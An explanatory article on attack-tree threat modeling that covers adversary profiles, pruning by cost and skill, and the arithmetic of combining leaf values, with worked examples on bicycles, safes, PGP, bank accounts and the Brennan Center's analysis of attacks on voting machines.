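# Attack trees with attacker costs: ruling out threats beyond a realistic adversary's means

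## What an attack tree is and how it rules attacks out

An attack tree is a diagram for working out how someone could defeat a system's security. The attacker's goal is at the top. Below it, the analyst lists the different ways to achieve that goal, then breaks each one into smaller and smaller steps until the remaining actions are too simple to be worth splitting. Engineers draw attack trees for software, power grids and military electronics.

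A finished attack tree usually shows more weaknesses than the system's owner can afford to fix. To help the owner choose among them, the analyst records what each step would demand of an attacker, such as money, skill or a risk of arrest, and compares those demands with what a particular attacker has or is willing to risk. The owner can then rule out attacks beyond that attacker's means and spend the budget elsewhere. This comparison is one way to answer the question "Secure from whom?", without which, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) held in *Attack Trees*, the word "security" has no meaning.

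### A bicycle in a basement

A thief's goal is to get a bicycle chained up in the shared basement of an apartment building. The thief can steal it from the basement or borrow it from the owner and never return it. The goal is an OR node because any one of its children achieves it. Stealing the bicycle from the basement requires both getting through the door and removing the lock, so it is an AND node, which needs all of its children. Each of those two steps is an OR node. The thief can get through the door by following a resident in or prying it open, and can remove the lock by cutting or picking it.

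The five actions at the bottom are the leaves. A leaf value is anything the analyst records on a leaf, and most leaves have several. The numbers here are invented.

| Leaf | Money | Skill | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a resident through the door | $0 | None | Slight |
| Pry the door open | $30 | None | Some noise |
| Cut the lock with a power grinder | $120 | Little | Some noise |
| Pick the lock | $40 | High | Slight |
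| Borrow the bicycle and keep it | $0 | None | Owner can name the thief |

An attack is a set of leaves that together are enough to reach the goal. This tree has five attacks. Four combine one of the two ways through the door with one of the two ways past the lock, and the fifth is borrowing.

An adversary profile states the resources and skills a type of attacker has and the risks he will accept. Suppose the thief can spend $200, cannot pick locks, tolerates some noise, and will not do anything that lets the owner identify him. Both attacks that involve picking the lock drop out because he lacks the skill. Borrowing drops out because he would not risk being identified. He could afford the $150 to pry the door and cut the lock, but he has no reason to, because walking in behind a resident and cutting the lock costs $120 and makes less noise. That leaves one attack for the owner to focus on.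 Setting attacks aside in this way is called pruning.

### The procedure, in order

Building an attack tree begins with listing attacks. Schneier advised analysts to draw a separate tree for each goal an attacker might have, list every attack on it they can think of, repeat this level by level, and then give the tree to someone else to add what they missed, possibly over several months. The list will still be incomplete. In his patent on the technique, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), Schneier proposed giving OR nodes an extra leaf labeled "unknown attack". An analyst who has thought about the system only briefly should assign that leaf a low cost, and one who has searched for a long time and is fairly confident should assign it a high cost. The leaf keeps the gap visible, but its cost reflects the analyst's diligence more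 than anything about the system, and calculations further up the tree can't make it more accurate.

The analyst then assigns a value to each leaf. Values can be yes-or-no entries (legal or illegal, special equipment or none) or quantities such as dollars and hours. In Schneier's patent, the analyst researches the system, reads security reports and interviews the people who run it. The interviews matter because staff may routinely do what the manual forbids, so a leaf marked "impossible" because of a written policy may be wrong.

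Then the analyst describes the adversary's money, skill, access and tolerance of risk. This description and the leaf values depend on each other. In O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a handbook on securing servers, the dollar figures on the sample tree assume an attacker who hires other people for every task. For an attacker who is a skilled intruder himself, hours of work might be a better measure. Because leaf values always depend on the attacker, an analyst who copies them from one tree to another without checking which attacker they assume can prune the wrong attacks.

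The next steps are to compare and discard, as in the bicycle thief example. The last step, which people are most tempted to skip, is to check again after every countermeasure. In the method described in Schneier's patent, the analyst calculates the value at the top of the tree, changes the affected leaves or adds new ones, corrects any AND or OR node that no longer holds, and recalculates. The difference between the two values is the effect of the change.

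Suppose the landlord installs a door that admits one person per key, so the thief can no longer follow a resident in. The crowbar attack, which was excluded only because an easier attack existed, now has to be considered again. It costs $150, which is within the thief's $200 budget, so the new door has raised the thief's cost by $30. If the owner had instead bought a lock that costs $300 to grind through, both cutting attacks would have exceeded the budget and this thief would have had no affordable attack. A different thief who can pick locks could still follow a resident in and take the bicycle for $40.

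### Finding threats with STRIDE

An analyst starting an attack tree needs a way to come up with leaves. The best-known aid is STRIDE, a set of six threat categories whose initials spell the name. It comes from *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft memo by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), written in the same year as Schneier's article.

Spoofing is pretending to be another user, for example by replaying a captured login. Tampering is changing data without authorization. Repudiation is doing something forbidden in a way that nobody can prove afterwards. Information disclosure is reading what one has no right to read. Denial of service is making a system unavailable, and elevation of privilege is gaining powers one was never granted, typically an administrator's.

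An analyst goes through a design part by part and asks which of the six STRIDE categories of threat could occur there. Microsoft trainers had earlier asked product teams simply to brainstorm, and found that people did much better with some structure. A Microsoft engineer conceded in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* that the categories overlap a good deal, since someone who has gained an administrator's powers can then tamper with data. The overlap hardly matters for a checklist meant to find threats, because listing the same threat twice does no harm.

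STRIDE does not order threats by attacker effort. Under information disclosure, Kohnfelder and Garg listed both intercepting unencrypted network traffic and exploiting a flawed authentication protocol to recover an encryption key. They called the first kind of attack simple and the second sophisticated, but the scheme makes no use of this distinction. They also observed that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link, but the six categories provide no way to identify that link. CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* accordingly lists ranking threats by risk as a separate task, to do after finding them.

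STRIDE and attack trees therefore combine naturally. Shostack + Associates, a threat-modeling consultancy, recommends trees for finding threats and for organizing threats found by another method. STRIDE can supply candidate leaves. The AND and OR nodes then show which combinations of leaves make up an attack, and the leaf values show who could carry it out.

### Where the method came from

According to *Attack Tree Origins*, published by Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, attack trees grew out of the fault trees engineers use to analyze accidents, probably in the late 1980s or early 1990s, and much of the early work took place inside an intelligence agency. Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories developed very similar "threat trees" for AT&T's federal command-and-control work, and Edward Amoroso described threat trees in a 1994 textbook.

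The idea of ignoring attacks that do not suit the attacker was in print before that. The National Research Council's *High-grade Threats* (1991), Appendix E of *Computers at Risk*, contrasted common hackers and criminals with a high-grade threat, an adversary able to organize an attack as an industrial enterprise. Such an adversary can build or buy a duplicate of the target system and experiment on it without alerting anyone. It raises money in advance, employs a full-time staff, and works hard to keep a successful attack secret so that it can exploit it for years. The council thought it impossible to guarantee any system against such an opponent. Designers who expected only hackers or common criminals could "ignore large classes of vulnerabilities", because a low-grade attacker looks for the easiest way in.

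Sorting attackers into only two grades is coarse. The US National Security Agency's *Threat and Vulnerability Model for Key Recovery (KR)* (February 1998) rates adversaries on several scales at once. In key recovery, a center keeps the secrets needed to decrypt users' messages so that an employer, or police with a warrant, can read them. The text in circulation is a scan by the publication FCW, which states that the scan is not an official NSA document. The scan jumbles the column headings of the adversary table, so the columns below follow the order in the accompanying prose.

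| Adversary | Resources | Access | Risk tolerance | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue user | Low | High | High | Get around the key-recovery system |
| Various espionage adversaries | High | Low | High | Read the user's traffic |
| Rogue key-recovery personnel | Low | High | Low | Personal gain |
| Rogue law-enforcement agent | Medium | Medium | Medium | Gain unauthorized access to users' traffic |

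The column of goals matters as much as the ratings. The rogue user wants to keep his own messages out of official hands and has little interest in stealing other people's secrets, so the NSA analysts noted that the tree for his objective looks different. An adversary with a different goal needs a separate tree, which can't be made by pruning the old one.

Salter, Saydjari and colleagues turned this kind of rating into a general rule in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (September 1998). They described adversaries by resources, access and risk tolerance, and held that defenders need countermeasures only for attacks that fit an adversary's resources and objectives. Two of the four authors worked for the NSA, one worked for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the fourth was Schneier. They presented the paper at a workshop where, according to Zurko's report *NSPW '98*,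 Saydjari advised finding and strengthening the weakest link, meaning the place where the adversary has the least work to do. At the same workshop, Laura Painton Swiler and Cynthia Phillips of Sandia National Laboratories described a related system in which the attacker's capabilities could change during the attack. They left human behavior out of their profiles because they could not work out how to quantify cleverness, which a table of highs and lows does not capture either.

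Schneier filed for his patent in December 1996 and brought the method to a wide readership with his 1999 article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine. Many related methods have appeared since. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) covers more than 30 methods based on diagrams of this general kind.

### Three reasons for discarding an attack

The bicycle thief passed over four attacks for different kinds of reasons. He could not pick the lock, would not risk borrowing the bicycle, and had an easier way than the crowbar. The attacks would become options again under quite different conditions, which crossing them out doesn't show. I know of no better argument for writing the reason next to each one.

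Inability is often the firmest of these grounds for a single adversary at a single moment, but adversaries can combine their means. In the NSA model, a corrupt employee of the recovery center holds the user's secret but typically lacks the resources to collect the encrypted messages. Foreign spies have plenty of money but no inside access. Neither can easily read the messages alone. The analysts saw, however, that the employee would probably sell his access to organized crime or a foreign service, and that spies who failed to break the center's technical protections might buy an insider. An insider and a buyer together have high resources and high access. No row of the table has that combination, so pruning row by row misses it. The NSA suggested splitting the service between two independent recovery agents, so that a buyer would have to corrupt both.

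As prices fall, adversaries can also afford attacks that were once beyond their means. The National Research Council expected cheaper computing to bring high-grade threats from new sources, and noted that the fast chips designers use to encrypt data also let attackers build machines to break the encryption.

Ruling out an attack because the attacker is unwilling to take the risk requires a judgment about his character and circumstances, since he could still carry it out. Schneier's example was a bored graduate student who studies a system's security but will not normally resort to bribery or blackmail. Members of organized crime may accept prison, and terrorists may accept death. The NSA analysts called the corrupt employee the most formidable threat to the recovery center because of his access, but added that he might lack the motivation and risk tolerance to use it. Debts or a grudge could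 suddenly motivate him, without any change to the system.

The existence of an easier attack is the weakest ground for ruling an attack out, because it depends on the rest of the tree. A rogue law-enforcement agent has no need to attack the encryption of a message when, as the NSA analysts remarked, his best opportunity is to ask the center for the secret. If the center starts checking warrants properly, the attacks he passed over should be reconsidered. Against a high-grade adversary, this ground can fail from the start. The National Research Council warned that such an adversary deliberately seeks out the most obscure vulnerability, because it can exploit that one longest. It may also attack at a level below the one the designers considered, for instance by altering the internal instructions of the processor that performs the encryption. An analyst who stopped at the encryption software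 would have no leaf for that attack.

Cheap attacks still matter with an adversary of this sort, because a brief break-in can give it inside information for the expensive attack. The council therefore wanted organizations to defend against ordinary hackers first. It recommended that those that considered a high-grade attack possible but unlikely think seriously about how to recover from one, because prevention would cost so much.

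## The safe: calculating which attacks an adversary can afford

An analyst can compare five attacks on a bicycle with the thief by eye, but the number of attacks grows much faster than the number of leaves. A goal with ten necessary steps, each with three options, has 30 leaves but 59,049 attacks. Amenaza's *A Step by Step Guide to Attack Tree-based Risk Analysis* says a typical tree has more than a hundred thousand attacks, which would mean about half a million comparisons for a handful of adversaries. That figure comes from a vendor, but the example above suggests it is plausible.

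The usual way to avoid listing every attack is to calculate upward from the leaves, one node at a time. Schneier's standard example is a safe.

### From the leaves to the goal

A burglar who wants to open the safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, persuade the installer to install it badly, or learn the combination. The burglar can learn the combination by finding it written down, or by threatening, blackmailing, bribing or eavesdropping on someone who knows it. Eavesdropping is the only AND node in the tree, because the burglar must listen in and get the person to say the combination aloud.

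| Leaf | Cost | Special equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | Yes |
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 | Yes |
| Have the safe installed badly | $100,000 | No |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | No |
| Threaten someone who knows it | $60,000 | No |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | $100,000 | No |
| Bribe someone who knows it | $20,000 | No |
| Listen to a conversation | $20,000 | Yes |
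| Get someone to say the combination | $40,000 | No |

The numbers are illustrative. They come from Schneier's patent, except for the costs of threats ($60,000) and bribes ($20,000), which follow the 1999 article. The patent has these two reversed.

An AND node costs the sum of its children, since the burglar has to pay for every step, so eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, since the burglar can choose among them. Getting the combination from a person therefore costs $20,000, the price of a bribe. Learning the combination also costs $20,000, because finding it written down costs more than a bribe. At the top of the tree, cutting the safe open is the cheapest of the four ways to open it, at $10,000.

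That figure rules out any burglar with less than $10,000. For a richer burglar, the analyst needs to know which attacks are affordable. Schneier supposed the safe's contents were worth $100,000 and kept only the attacks costing less than that, a crude form of pruning by profit. That excludes blackmail and the bad installation, leaving six of the eight attacks.

A burglar without special equipment can't cut the safe open, pick the lock or eavesdrop, so his cheapest attack is the $20,000 bribe. Suppose the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, and bribing him now costs $80,000. The burglar would then hire thugs to threaten him instead, for $60,000. An unequipped burglar with $50,000 can no longer afford any attack, but one who owns a cutting torch can still get in for $10,000.

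The same property of the minimum explains what Schneier found when he drew a tree for PGP, an e-mail encryption program. The attacker's goal was to read an encrypted message. One way is to break the recipient's RSA key, which protects the key to each message. The attacker can also photograph the screen while the recipient reads the message, record the passphrase as the recipient types it, or guess the passphrase, which is far easier than guessing a random 128-bit key. Breaking RSA was far from the cheapest child of its OR node, so doubling the key length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, a choice users worried about, did not change the cost of reading the message.

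Someone analyzing a larger system that uses PGP can enter the value at the top of the PGP tree as a single leaf in the larger tree. Schneier hoped analysts would build libraries of such trees, so that nobody had to be an expert in both cryptography and safes. But a single value doesn't show which steps produced it, and that matters when the same step also appears elsewhere in the larger tree.

### When the arithmetic is valid

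In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk worked out which quantities an analyst can calculate this way. They treated a tree as just a way to write down a set of attacks. If two analysts group the steps differently but describe the same attacks, a sound calculation must give both the same answer.

In their scheme, an analyst specifies a set of possible values, an operation for OR nodes and an operation for AND nodes. The order and grouping of a node's children must not affect the result. In addition, the AND operation must distribute over the OR operation:

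x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)

An analyst calculates the left side by working up a tree in which step x is necessary and is followed by a choice between y and z. He calculates the right side by listing the two complete attacks and comparing them. For cost, the condition becomes x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z), which is always true. Choosing the cheaper second step and then adding the cost of x gives the same answer as adding first.

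Other questions need other operations:

| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Minimum | Sum |
| What is the least skill that suffices? | Minimum | Maximum |
| What is the most damage an attack can do? | Maximum | Sum |
| What is the best chance of success, if steps succeed independently? | Maximum | Product |
| Is an attack possible? | Yes if any child is | Yes if every child is |
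| Does every attack need special equipment? | Yes if every child does | Yes if any child does |

The skill needed at an AND node is the maximum among its children, because a burglar who can manage the hardest step can manage the easier ones too. The two yes-or-no questions, whether an attack is possible and whether it needs equipment, follow opposite rules. An OR node is possible if any child is possible, but it needs equipment only if every child does. At an AND node, a single impossible step blocks the attack, and a single step that needs equipment forces the burglar to obtain it.

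Similar questions about an attack tree can require different calculations. One version of the safe tree in Schneier's patent gives each step's chance of success. Listening in has a 60% chance and getting someone to say the combination has a 20% chance, so eavesdropping succeeds 12% of the time if the two are independent, compared with 80% for cutting. Another version gives the probability that the burglar will try each method: 30% for picking the lock, 30% for cutting, 25% for learning the combination and 15% for the bad installation. These probabilities must add up to 100%, and the largest of them is not the chance of opening the safe. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) similarly argue in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* that no one can say what a scenario costs until someone specifies whose costs are meant and whether they should be minimal, maximal or average.

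Mauw and Oostdijk also gave a sensible question that fails the test: what would it cost to defend against every attack? Blocking one attack means blocking its cheapest step, so AND is the minimum. Blocking all the attacks means paying for each, so OR is the sum. Suppose an intruder must open a door, and must first steal the key, force the lock or pick the lock. In this invented example, barring the door costs $300 and preventing each of the other three steps costs $400. Working up the tree, the analyst adds the three $400 steps to get $1,200, then takes the minimum of that and $300, which is $300. If he lists the three attacks separately, he gets $900, because he counts the $300 bar three times. The two trees contain the same attacks, so the result depends on how the analyst drew them.

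Pruning the diagram itself, by deleting every node that fails a test, works only if the test meets a further condition. If an AND node passes, all its children must pass, and if an OR node passes, at least one child must. The test "costs no more than the budget" meets this condition, but "does not cost exactly $10" does not. Mauw and Oostdijk illustrated the problem with a tree for stealing a password by looking over someone's shoulder. The attacker approaches the victim, makes small talk and watches the keystrokes, at $5 a step. If the first two steps are grouped under their own node, that node costs $10 and is deleted, leaving an attack in which the attacker only has to watch the keystrokes.

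Mauw and Oostdijk state as a theorem that, under this condition, pruning the diagram gives the same result as pruning the list of attacks. That seems too strong for budgets. Suppose an attack's first step costs $5,000, its second costs either $5,000 or $50,000, and the attacker has $52,000. He can afford every leaf, and the goal costs as little as $10,000, so pruning the diagram deletes nothing. But the attack that uses the $50,000 step costs $55,000, which is more than he has. The condition ensures that pruning a tree by budget never deletes an affordable attack, which is the guarantee a defender needs most. Pruning can still leave some unaffordable attacks in place, and the analyst has to add up the cost of each remaining attack to find them.

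### One bribe that does two jobs

Even that guarantee fails when one step helps in two places. Suppose an intruder needs a badge and a door code to enter an office. Copying a badge costs $3,000 and filming someone entering the code costs $4,000. Bribing the guard costs $5,000 and gets the intruder both.

Working upward, the analyst finds that the cheapest way to get the badge costs $3,000 and the cheapest way to get the code costs $4,000, for a total of $7,000. He wrongly concludes that an intruder with $6,000 can't get in, when a single $5,000 bribe to the guard would buy both. Bribery was not the cheapest way to get either item alone, so he discarded it at each of the first two nodes, before reaching the node where it would have been the best choice.

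This is the more dangerous error, because the defender stops worrying about an attack the adversary can carry out. It is also easy to make, since a stolen password may open several systems and an insider may provide access to many parts of a building. Libraries of ready-made trees make it easier, because two numbers calculated by different people may both include the shared step without showing it.

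The distributive law does not prevent a shared step from being counted twice. Mauw and Oostdijk let a step occur more than once in an attack and count it every time, which is correct if the guard demands a second bribe for the code. If one bribe is enough, combining a value with itself must leave it unchanged. Addition does not do this, since 5 + 5 is not 5, so the upward calculation does not work for money when steps are shared. It still works for skill, which is combined by taking the maximum, because an attacker who needs a skill twice needs no more of it than one who needs it once.

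### Low cost and low skill in different attacks

A second error comes from calculating each leaf value separately. Suppose one attack on a system costs $10,000 and takes high skill, while another costs $50,000 and takes little skill. The minimum cost of $10,000 comes from the first attack, but the minimum skill level comes from the second. An attacker with $20,000 and little skill therefore appears to meet both requirements but can't carry out either attack.

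Here the defender wastes money on an adversary who was never a threat. The analyst can sometimes avoid this by deleting every leaf the attacker cannot perform and then calculating the cheapest attack from the rest. This works for skill and special equipment because they limit each step separately. With the high-skill attack removed, the minimum cost is $50,000, which is more than the attacker has. The same method finds the cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment.

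The fix does not work for two quantities that both add up over an attack, such as money and time. Suppose an attack has two necessary steps, and each takes either one day for $10,000 or ten days for $1,000. An attacker with $12,000 and twelve days can succeed by doing one step quickly and the other slowly, which costs $11,000 and takes eleven days. An analyst who checked only the cheapest attack and the fastest would wrongly rule him out, because the cheapest takes twenty days and the fastest costs $20,000.

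The remedy is to carry several candidates up the tree instead of a single best value. The Pareto front is the set of attacks that no other attack matches or beats on every leaf value while beating them on at least one. At an OR node, the analyst pools the candidates from all the children. At an AND node, he forms every combination of one candidate from each child and works out its total money and time. In both cases he then drops any candidate for which another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. In the two-step example, the front at the top contains three attacks:

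| Attack | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps fast | $20,000 | 2 days |
| One fast, one slow | $11,000 | 11 days |
| Both steps slow | $2,000 | 20 days |

If an attacker can carry out any attack at all, he can carry out at least one on the front, because every attack left off the front has a replacement on it that requires no more of him. So if every attack on the front is beyond his means, the analyst can rule him out.

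When the eight attacks on the safe are compared by cost and need for special equipment, the front consists of only cutting, at $10,000 with equipment, and bribery, at $20,000 without it. The other six should still stay in the file, because after the pay rise, threats at $60,000 replace bribery on the front.

### The most damage a budget can buy

Defenders may also want to know how much harm an attacker with a given budget could do. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) assigned damage to every node an attack reaches, not only to the goal, because attacks can be harmful even when they fail. For example, thieves who blow up a cash machine without getting the money still wreck the machine.

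Their example is a factory whose production an attacker wants to stop. A cyberattack costs him 1 unit. He can also destroy the production robot by forcing a door, for 2, and planting a bomb, for 3. The forced door does $10,000 of damage, the loss of the robot $100,000 and the halt in production $200,000. The Pareto front now pairs low cost with high damage:

| What the attacker does | Cost | Damage |
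|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Forced door and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

With a budget of 2 the attacker can do at most $200,000 of damage, and with 4 at most $210,000. Planting the bomb costs 3 and does no damage unless the attacker also forces the door, so at that leaf it looks worse than doing nothing. An analyst working up the tree who dropped it there would miss the most destructive attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore recorded a third value for each candidate, whether the attack has reached the current node, and kept candidates that might do more damage higher up.

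They also proved that deciding whether some attack stays within a budget and does at least a given amount of damage is NP-complete. A proposed attack is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof builds on the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Weight corresponds to cost and value to damage, and even a tree with a single node above its leaves can reproduce the problem. Finding the cheapest attack on a tree without shared steps is much easier and takes one pass from the leaves to the top.

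The front can also become very large. If the leaves cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each does damage equal to its cost, every combination of leaves is on the front, so 20 leaves give more than a million points. Practical trees are usually easier to compute. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga's experiments, working up from the leaves and discarding candidates along the way cut some calculations from several hours to less than a tenth of a second.

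For trees with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga used integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. Each node gets a variable that is 1 if the attack reaches it and 0 otherwise. An AND node can be 1 only if all its children are, and an OR node only if at least one child is. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the leaves set to 1. The guard's bribe has only one variable, so the attacker pays for it once however many nodes it helps him reach, and the program would find the $5,000 attack on the office. They left open the case in which steps are shared and may also fail.

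### Adding the defender's budget

An attack-defense tree includes countermeasures in the diagram, whereas so far the defender has only changed a leaf and recalculated. In the version that Kordy and colleagues use, any node can have a countermeasure, the countermeasure can have steps of its own, and the attacker can counter it. Their example is an attack on a server. An insider needs a connection to the internal network and a colleague's login. An outsider can attack over the internet unless a properly configured firewall stops him, or someone can steal the machine. An attack node with a countermeasure succeeds if the attack works and the countermeasure does not, so the firewall defeats the outsider. The attacker still wins, because the goal is an OR node and the other two ways remain open.

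Defenders also have limited budgets. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) calculates how the attacker's minimum cost changes with what the defender spends. The defender first chooses a set of countermeasures, then the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works. In a small example, one attack costs 5 and the defender can block it for 4, while another costs 10 and the defender can block it for 8.

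| The defender blocks | Defender pays | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 0 | 5 |
| The cheap attack | 4 | 10 |
| The expensive attack | 8 | 5 |
| Both attacks | 12 | No attack works |

Blocking only the expensive attack is a waste, since the attacker would use the cheap one anyway. The other three rows form the Pareto front, which shows how much the defender must spend to keep the safe out of a given adversary's reach. Spending 4 is enough against an attacker with a budget of 7, but the defender has to spend 12 against one with 10 or more. Spending an amount between 4 and 12 gives no more protection than spending 4.

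Copae and colleagues then applied the method to a published tree for stealing money from a bank account, either with a stolen card at a cash machine or through online banking. The online theft requires a username and a password, and one phishing message can obtain both. The researchers calculated the front twice, first counting the cost of phishing separately for each item and then counting it only once. The costs have no unit.

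| | No spending | First improvement | Second improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing counted twice | Thief pays 90 | Defender spends 30, thief pays 150 | Defender spends 50, thief pays 165 |
| Phishing counted once | Thief pays 80 | Defender spends 20, thief pays 90 | Defender spends 50, thief pays 140 |

In the first calculation, spending 30 on a cover for the cash machine's keypad raises the thief's cost from 90 to 150. But the cover does not stop the online attack, which costs only 80. A defender relying on this calculation would buy the cover and wrongly rule out a thief with a budget of 100, who could still empty the account online. Copae and colleagues note that earlier methods would have given only the final figure of 140, which assumes a defender with unlimited money.

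Counting shared steps correctly takes much more computing. Copae and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that branches on one countermeasure or attack step at a time and merges branches that continue identically. Each step appears at most once on any path, so the calculation never counts its cost twice. Countermeasures come first because the attacker chooses after seeing them. On randomly generated trees of 300 to 325 nodes, this method took roughly a thousand seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the upward calculation, which is correct only when no steps are shared. Avoiding the keypad mistake is well worth a quarter of an hour. Neither method can correct a wrong leaf value, and whether people can estimate those values reliably is a separate question.

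## Voting systems: counting conspirators and counting profit

An attacker's budget rules out very few attacks on an election, because candidates and their supporters legally spend more on winning than most methods of cheating would cost. Analysts deciding which attacks on a voting system to worry about therefore needed another measure of difficulty. A group in the United States counted the people who would have to keep the attack secret, and a group in Estonia calculated whether the attack would be profitable.

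### Counting the people who must keep quiet

In 2006 a task force set up by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *The Machinery of Democracy*. The task force, which Lawrence Norden chaired and which included Schneier, catalogued more than 120 attacks on three kinds of voting machine. The first records votes only electronically, usually from a touchscreen. The second also prints a paper record for the voter to check. The third is a scanner at the polling place that reads paper ballots.

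The task force broke each attack into steps and estimated the smallest number of informed participants who could carry them out. An informed participant is someone whose help the attack needs and who knows enough to stop or expose it, so a technician who installs a corrupted program in good faith does not count. The task force reasoned that each extra conspirator might confess, boast or make a mistake, and that anyone who refuses to join could also go to the police.

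To compare attacks, the task force combined the 2004 presidential results of ten closely fought states into an imaginary state called Pennasota, where Tom Jefferson is about to beat Johnny Adams for governor by some 80,000 votes, or 2.3 percent. Adams's supporters plan to switch 51,891 votes, or 1.5 percent of the total. Each switched vote takes one from Jefferson and gives one to Adams, so the margin moves by 103,782 and Adams wins by more than 20,000. If his supporters bought those votes from individual voters, nearly 52,000 people would know about the scheme. Vote buying takes no skill and little money per vote, but judged by the number of people who must know about it, it is close to hopeless in a statewide race.

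The task force explained in Appendix C why it had not used money instead. The attacks in the catalogue cost little compared with government budgets and with what campaigns already spend legally, so a limit on money would have excluded almost nothing. Cost is a sensible measure when the attacker wants money, since nobody rational spends $100,000 to steal $90,000. The task force also rejected the time an attack takes, which testing laboratories use to rate safes, because someone who plans to rig an election knows its date years ahead, while a safecracker has to finish before the guard comes back.

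### Stuffing ballot boxes and altering software

Ballot stuffing shows how the count works. The attackers steal or print ballots, mark them and feed them through the scanners. They also have to alter the lists of people who voted so that the totals match. The task force assumed that five people would obtain and mark the ballots and that each polling place would need two more, one for the scanner and one for the list. Stuffing ballots at n polling places therefore takes 5 + 2n people.

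The minimum n depends on how many false ballots the attackers can add at a polling place before someone notices. Suppose, in round numbers that are not the task force's, that each polling place has 1,000 voters and the attackers dare to add 150 ballots at each. An added ballot moves the margin by only one vote, so they need 103,782 of them, spread over 692 polling places. That takes 1,389 people. If they dared to add only 50 ballots at each, they would need more than 4,000 people.

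Altering the software is different because one program can run on every machine. The task force judged this the least difficult way to change a close statewide election on all three kinds of machine. It concluded that one person with enough technical knowledge and access to the software at the right time could succeed if officials took only basic precautions. That person might work for a company that supplies a standard component, such as the operating system, and never enter an election office.

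The attack still has many necessary steps. The programmer has to get the code into the machines and past inspection, make it behave normally during tests, tell it which candidate to favor, and leave no obvious trace. The same programmer can do all of these, just as one bribe to the guard bought both the badge and the door code, so counting one person per step would wrongly give a team of five or more.

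Software also lets the attacker spread the fraud thinly. If each polling place has 1,000 voters, switching 15 votes at each one is enough, so no local result looks strange.

Two countermeasures take away much of this advantage. In a routine audit, officials pick polling places at random after the election and compare the paper records with the electronic totals. If the program has switched votes everywhere and left the paper correct, the first polling place they check will show the discrepancy. The attacker can confine the fraud to a fifth of polling places and switch 75 votes in each, but an audit of 20 places has only about a 1 percent chance of missing all the affected ones. To avoid detection, he has to corrupt the auditors or replace the paper, and either requires more people.

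The other countermeasure, parallel testing, also works on machines without paper. On election day, officials set aside randomly chosen machines, cast a known set of votes on them as realistically as they can, and check the totals. If a program switches votes on a machine under test, the totals will be wrong. To avoid detection, an attacker can design the program to switch votes only after a secret signal, such as an odd sequence of touches on the screen, which someone has to give at the real polling place. The task force called this signal a "cryptic knock".

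With the same invented polling places as before, and 75 switched votes at each one attacked, the comparison looks like this:

| Attack | People at polling places | Whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot stuffing | 1,384 | 1,389 |
| Altered software, basic precautions | 0 | 1 |
| Altered software that needs a signal at each polling place | 692 | 693 |

Parallel testing raises the number of people an attack requires from one to hundreds, though it does not make the attack program any harder to write. The larger number helps a defender who relies on leaks. This gain disappears if the machines have wireless components, because an attacker may then be able to signal many of them without recruiting insiders. The task force recommended banning such components, which only New York and Minnesota had done for all machines.

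It also warned that a paper record is of little use unless someone checks it. Twenty-six states required paper records in 2006, but only 12 of them required regular audits. Norden and Vandewalker (2017), in *Securing Elections from Foreign Interference*, found that the number of states requiring audits had risen to 26, though many of the audits were too weak to find a software error large enough to change a result. Fourteen states still used paperless machines.

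### What a head count leaves out

The task force acknowledged that counting people mostly ignores skill. Hiding instructions inside an innocent-looking file may require fewer accomplices than sending them over a wireless network at the polling place, so it ranks as the easier attack, although it probably takes much more expertise. A programmer who can steal the Pennasota election alone is rare. A party with a thousand loyal volunteers and no programmer could carry out different attacks, but the ranking does not distinguish between these two attackers.

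Insiders count the same as anyone else, so five senior election officials make a team of five, just as five friends do, although the friends are easier to recruit. Recruiting is also easier when the attacker can choose whom to recruit. Someone who wants to swap ballot boxes on their way to the county office can start with the people he has already recruited and attack the places where they work, but to corrupt an audit he needs the specific people on the audit team. The task force considered counting insiders separately and decided that it would not have changed the results much, because the attacks with the smallest teams did not depend on well-placed officials.

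Logistics are missing as well. Suppose an attacker alters the software on machines with paper trails and plans to replace the paper before the audit. He has to find out which votes the software changed, print matching records and substitute them, and a single failed substitution may expose the attack. A small team can do this in principle, but doing it across a whole state without a mistake is much harder.

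The task force thought much of the quarrel between election officials and computer scientists came from different views of the logistics and skill an attack required. Officials had handled tons of paper and knew how ballots go missing, so they distrusted paper and found software attacks far-fetched. Computer scientists knew how practical software attacks were but had little idea how to organize a paper fraud, so they underrated that threat. Counting conspirators gave both groups a rough common scale for comparing attacks.

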